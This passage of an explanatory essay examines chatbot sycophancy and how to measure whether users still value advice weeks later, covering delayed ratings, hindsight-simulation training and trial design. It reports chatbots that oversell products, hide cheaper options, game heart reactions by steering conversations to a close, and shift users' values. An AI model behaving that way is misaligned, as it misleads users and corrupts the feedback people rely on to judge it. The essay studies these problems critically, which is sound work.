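The protesters were also a small group. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from 381. Even 6,270 is only about one account for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. Many others may have agreed without posting, but the posts can't show how many because they mainly record the preferences of people who cared enough to campaign.

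Users rejected a flattering GPT-4o in April and protested to keep GPT-4o in August, but OpenAI had withdrawn the April update within days, so the August protesters were defending other versions of the model. Users could dislike an abrupt increase in flattery and still miss a moderately agreeable chatbot, which would fit the experiments in which making the default more sycophantic did not raise ratings. The two protests may also have come from different people, and nobody has followed the same users through both.

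Outside researchers can't easily settle this now. Wu reports that the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, before both the April update and the version that people campaigned to keep. Researchers who used it in a new experiment would be testing neither of those later versions.

### How departures can raise the average rating

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, most of the people still choosing it presumably liked it a lot, so their average rating would have been a poor guide to what everyone else thought. When users leave, the ranking of two chatbots by average rating can even reverse.

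Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people use a flattering chatbot. Of these, 80 have noticed no errors and rate it 6 out of 7, and the other 20 have found an error and rate it 2. The average is

(80 × 6 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 5.2.

A candid chatbot has a steady average of 5.4, so it is slightly ahead. Then 12 of the 20 disappointed users leave the flattering chatbot, and its average becomes

(80 × 6 + 8 × 2) / 88 = 5.64.

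The flattering chatbot now appears better by 0.24 points. Just six departures would have put it slightly ahead. If the company counted the last rating of everyone who left, the average would still be 5.2.

The company might notice that it had lost 12 users, but new users can hide the loss. If 12 people join and rate the chatbot 6 on their first day, it has 100 users again and an average rating of 5.68. The new users' ratings may not last, because they haven't had time to find an error.

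Some of the rise in Claude's thumbs-up ratings between 2024 and 2025 could have come from departures like these. Better models could also explain it, and Sharma and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because they didn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

Departures can also be misleading, because people stop using a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice, such as its price, a rival's new feature or no longer needing help. A tenant who has found a flat has no more questions about leases, however good the advice was. Companies have ratings and the dates of each user's visits, but they usually lack a record of how the advice turned out, which they would need to tell whether errors drove people away.

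## Asking for the rating later and training on it

A company can learn more about how its chatbot's advice turned out by asking users to rate the same conversation again. It can ask after a fixed delay, wait until the user knows the outcome, or show people a simulated outcome instead of waiting.

### Asking again after a day, a week or a month

A company can ask users to rate an old conversation again at almost no cost. The request has to include the conversation, because many users will have forgotten what they asked and would otherwise rate the chatbot in general. After a day, the new rating mostly shows whether a pleasant mood has worn off. After a week, some users will know how their friend or boss reacted. After a month, more will know, but fewer will reply.

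People also change their judgments for no obvious reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Even when they had originally called one answer much better, they chose it again only 74% of the time.

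Ten people is a tiny sample, but if a team found that a third of its users had changed their minds after a month, it couldn't attribute this to experience without knowing how many would have changed their minds anyway. It should also follow up with all users, not just those who pressed thumbs-up. Some of those were just in a good mood that day, so their average rating would fall even if nothing had happened since.

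Low response rates are harder to fix. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) paid people to decide over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. If 80% of a chatbot's users reply and rate it 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, the average for all users could be anywhere from 4.6 to 5.8, depending on how the other 20% would rate it.

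### Asking once the user knows the outcome

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension meant to collect a second rating at the right moment. It requests a first rating after a conversation about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. It then searches the user's Gmail for a message that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it shows the conversation again and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently.

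Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and got both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of those. They also lowered 20 of the 23 accuracy ratings they changed. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

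This study demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence that trust falls. The changes came from only eight people. Of the five measures, only trust changed statistically significantly (p = 0.045), and that result wouldn't survive a correction for testing five. Nobody rated the conversations again without a triggering email, so the decline could reflect the passage of time or the wording of the question. The study also didn't compare a more flattering chatbot with a less flattering one.

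Surveying people repeatedly can change what they think. One participant said the surveys had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was, and she became more sceptical of its praise. That may have been good for her, but it makes her unrepresentative of users who are never surveyed.

This method takes more work than a simple reminder, because the company has to get permission to look for the outcome and then detect it. The outcome could take seconds to appear for code or years for a career choice. A matching email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and the extension misses anything that happens in person or on a phone.

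Luck matters less when a company compares two chatbots than when it judges a single conversation. Good advice sometimes fails, so one bad outcome is weak evidence that the advice was bad. But if one chatbot's advice works 70% of the time and the other's 50%, a company that randomly assigns 1,000 users to each will clearly see the difference.

Misplaced blame doesn't average out in the same way. A chatbot that keeps telling users that other people are at fault may also teach them to blame others when its advice fails. The tenant who lost her flat could give the chatbot a good rating five weeks later because she blames the landlord. The chatbot's sycophancy would then make its delayed ratings too high.

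### Why immediate ratings reward high expectations

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating of advice is partly a prediction. A shopper who has just been told which television to buy hasn't used it yet, so she rates how good she expects it to be. A chatbot can raise that rating by helping her choose better or by making her expect too much.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a shopper's satisfaction with a television would be 5 out of 5 if it has 8K resolution and 1 if it doesn't, and that there is a 50% chance that it does. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she expects 3. If it assures her that the television has 8K and she becomes 95% sure, she expects 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8. If she buys it, her actual satisfaction will average 3 either way. The unfounded assurance raises her immediate rating by 1.8 points but doesn't raise the average rating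 after delivery.

In the general version of the argument, the immediate rating is the expected value of the outcome according to the user's beliefs, which the chatbot can influence. The hindsight rating uses an outcome from a separate simulation, called a world model, whose input doesn't include what the chatbot told the user. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't make the simulated outcome more favourable by exaggerating to the user.

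Liang and colleagues also show how the error shrinks as the user sees more of the consequences. If each day counts for a fraction γ of the day before, the error remaining after *n* days is at most γ*ⁿ* of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. For someone who cares 10% less about each successive day (γ = 0.9), this limit is 48% after a week and 4% after a month. For someone who cares only 1% less (γ = 0.99), the limit is still 74% after a month. A week may therefore be long enough to judge a restaurant recommendation but not advice about leaving a job.

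### Training on simulated outcomes

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS, puts this argument into practice. In the main shopping experiments, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers created a shop with three options and gave the customer a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see all the product details and the customer couldn't.
2. The chatbot answered the customer's questions.
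3. A larger language model, playing the customer, chose one of the options or bought nothing.
4. The simulation revealed whether the purchase met the requirement.
5. The simulated customer compared two such shopping trips and picked the one with the better service.
6. The researchers trained the chatbot on these choices.

For comparison, they trained another chatbot the same way but left out step 4, so the customer judged the service before learning the outcome. They did not use human ratings to train either chatbot. In a separate check with real people, the simulated customer agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all ten scenarios.

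When Liang and colleagues left out the outcome in training one of their small models, simulated customers were very satisfied with a chatbot that served them badly. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while goal success, which the researchers call "true utility", fell to −0.71. With the outcome included, satisfaction was only 0.41, but goal success was 0.18.

Goal success is −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

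### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, each of whom considered one imaginary purchase. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and the chatbot replied with pre-generated answers. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

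| Measure | Trained without outcomes | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Goal success | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots, but their ratings after the outcome differed by more than a full point.

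Among people who used the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. There was no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Training on these ratings may therefore make them a less useful measure of quality, so a company can't assume that a rating which worked well for last year's model will still work for one trained to maximise it.

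### What the shopping study leaves untested

The median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes, so the "hindsight" rating came only minutes after the first. Participants had no time to forget the conversation, get used to the chatbot or start using another. They also weren't spending their own money. The study shows how people react to an outcome, but not how they feel about a conversation a month later.

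The outcome was also unusually clear, because the television either had 8K resolution or it didn't, and a buyer who had been wrongly told that it did knew whom to blame. A question such as whether a man should have apologised to his brother has no answer that can be revealed in one sentence.

The chatbot's fault was overselling, which is related to sycophancy but isn't the same. The customer had no opinion for the chatbot to agree with, and the researchers didn't vary the amount of praise. They also ran a standard test of whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's preferences, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained without outcomes scored 0.700, and the version trained with them scored 0.667. The differences are in the expected direction but small.

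Revealing only the outcome of the customer's own choice lets a chatbot mislead people in a new way. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied, because it had adjustable racks and nothing revealed that the cheaper model did too. A user can likewise stay satisfied with flattering career advice, because she never sees how the career she turned down would have gone.

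Simulating the outcomes of personal advice would be much harder. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that simulated users drift into unrealistic scenarios over long periods. The chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome through persuasion, but it can still learn the simulation's errors. If simulated friends always forgave people who refused to apologise, training would reward advice not to apologise.

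Asking people to imagine the outcome is easier than waiting for it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters ranked answers by how much they would benefit someone who followed them for the next few months. This might make raters think beyond their first impression, but they are still predicting the outcome, and persuasive advice can distort their predictions.

### Training on signs that users will return

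Developers can also train on an immediate reaction that predicts later behaviour. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which had predicted whether users returned. In a test on real users, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, or about 28 extra per 100,000 messages.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some cases the chatbot kept trying to end conversations that the user hadn't finished. Its helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Hearts had predicted return visits among users of a chatbot that hadn't been trained to get them, but the live test of this chatbot measured hearts and not return visits. It seems unlikely that cutting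 conversations short made people want to come back.

Training on return visits directly would avoid this problem, though Han and colleagues say such long-term signals are much harder to model. Some people, like the business owner whose presentation failed, also return to chatbots they don't trust.

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it promised in a post to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in its feedback. A few months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, and that it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Neither post explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction or how much that satisfaction counts in training.

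Several researchers have called for the same change. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes the problem of relying on immediate preferences, Mitchell and colleagues want preference datasets that cover longer periods, and *Position* (2026) suggests that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. These are only proposals. Liang and colleagues trained on simulated outcomes and Han and colleagues on hearts, so neither project shows what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on ratings people gave after seeing how its advice turned out.

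### A procedure for comparing two versions

Suppose a team has built a more agreeable version of its chatbot and wants to know whether users will still prefer it to the current version after a month.

1. **Write down the decision rule.** The team might agree to release the new version only if its average rating after a month is no more than 0.1 points below the current one's, and users don't follow its wrong answers more often.
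2. **Assign users at random to three chatbots:** the new version, the current default and a neutral one.
3. **Let people leave.** Pay them for answering surveys, and pay the same whether or not they still use the chatbot.
4. **Collect immediate ratings from a random sample of conversations,** instead of waiting for users to press a button.
5. **Ask everyone again after a week and a month,** with the old conversation on screen and the old rating hidden. Include people who have left, and count them in the group to which they were first assigned.
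6. **Show a random half the correct answers before they rate again.** This works only for questions that have one. For personal advice, ask what happened before asking for the rating.
7. **Measure reliance separately.** Give users new questions with known answers, record how often they follow the chatbot when it is wrong, and correct any mistakes afterwards.

Developers have to set the decision rule before they see the ratings because good ratings are hard to overrule, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style without telling them to look for sycophancy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly recommends deciding beforehand what would count as a harmful change, and treating approval, use and outcomes separately.

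The comparison needs a lot of people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the live quarrel experiment, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 770 delayed ratings per chatbot. If 40% of users reply, about 1,900 users must be recruited per chatbot. Testing whether the correct answers change the new version's lead by 0.2 points takes four times as many people. This would be expensive for a university, but a company with millions of users could do it easily.

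The table shows some possible results for the new version compared with the default.

| Immediate rating | After a month, answers not shown | After a month, answers shown | Other result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Reliance on wrong answers unchanged | The preference lasts, even when users know about the errors |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | – | Users prefer it only while they can't see its errors |
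| Higher | Same | Same | – | The lead was a first impression, or users tired of the agreement |
| Higher | Higher only among those who stayed | Higher only among those who stayed | More users left | Departures created the lasting lead |
| Same | Same | Same | Both rated above neutral | Users like agreement but already get enough |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Users follow more wrong answers | Users approve of a chatbot that misleads them more |

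Most real results will be less clear. Users might prefer the new version for discussing quarrels and the default for tax questions, so the team should also decide in advance which topics to analyse separately.

### When the user's standards have changed

A user can know how a chatbot's advice turned out, remember the conversation perfectly and still be wrong to approve of the advice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about an old friend who often criticises her. It tells her that real friends are supportive, and she stops seeing the friend. A month later she gives the advice top marks because she now believes that real friends don't criticise, a standard she got from the chatbot. The Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories and expressed no regret after cutting off relatives are a more extreme case.

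If a chatbot can change what people value, training it on delayed ratings could reward it for doing so. Changing someone's values would take longer than getting a thumbs-up for a compliment, but the resulting ratings would look more trustworthy.

One response is to ask users beforehand what they hope to achieve and later judge the advice by whether it helped them do so. If the woman had written that she wanted to get on better with her friend, the advice would have failed by that measure. But people also change their standards for good reasons. Someone who starts out wanting to please a bullying boss and ends up wanting a different job may have received excellent advice.

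Keswani and colleagues ran into this problem with the kidney decisions. Participants changed their answers to repeated scenarios 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers argue that AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that choices alone don't reveal which is which. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided it is irrelevant or may just want to finish the survey.

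Random assignment can at least show whether the chatbot caused the change. The team could ask all three groups the same questions about what they expect from friends, before and after the trial. If only users of the agreeable version come to think that friends shouldn't criticise them, the chatbot caused the change. The trial can't show whether those users are better off.

The team can also tell users about the change and ask whether they endorse it. The woman might reconsider if she learned that the chatbot gives nearly everyone the same verdict on their friends. If she still approves, her approval counts for more, though she may be defending a decision she can't easily undo.

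The best protection is to also measure things that don't depend on the user's approval, such as whether she followed wrong answers, whether she is still in touch with the people she asked about, or how those people describe what happened. *Position* cites research in which people readily followed chatbots' personal advice but their well-being didn't improve. A delayed rating alone might not show this, because someone who feels no better after a month may still think the advice was good.
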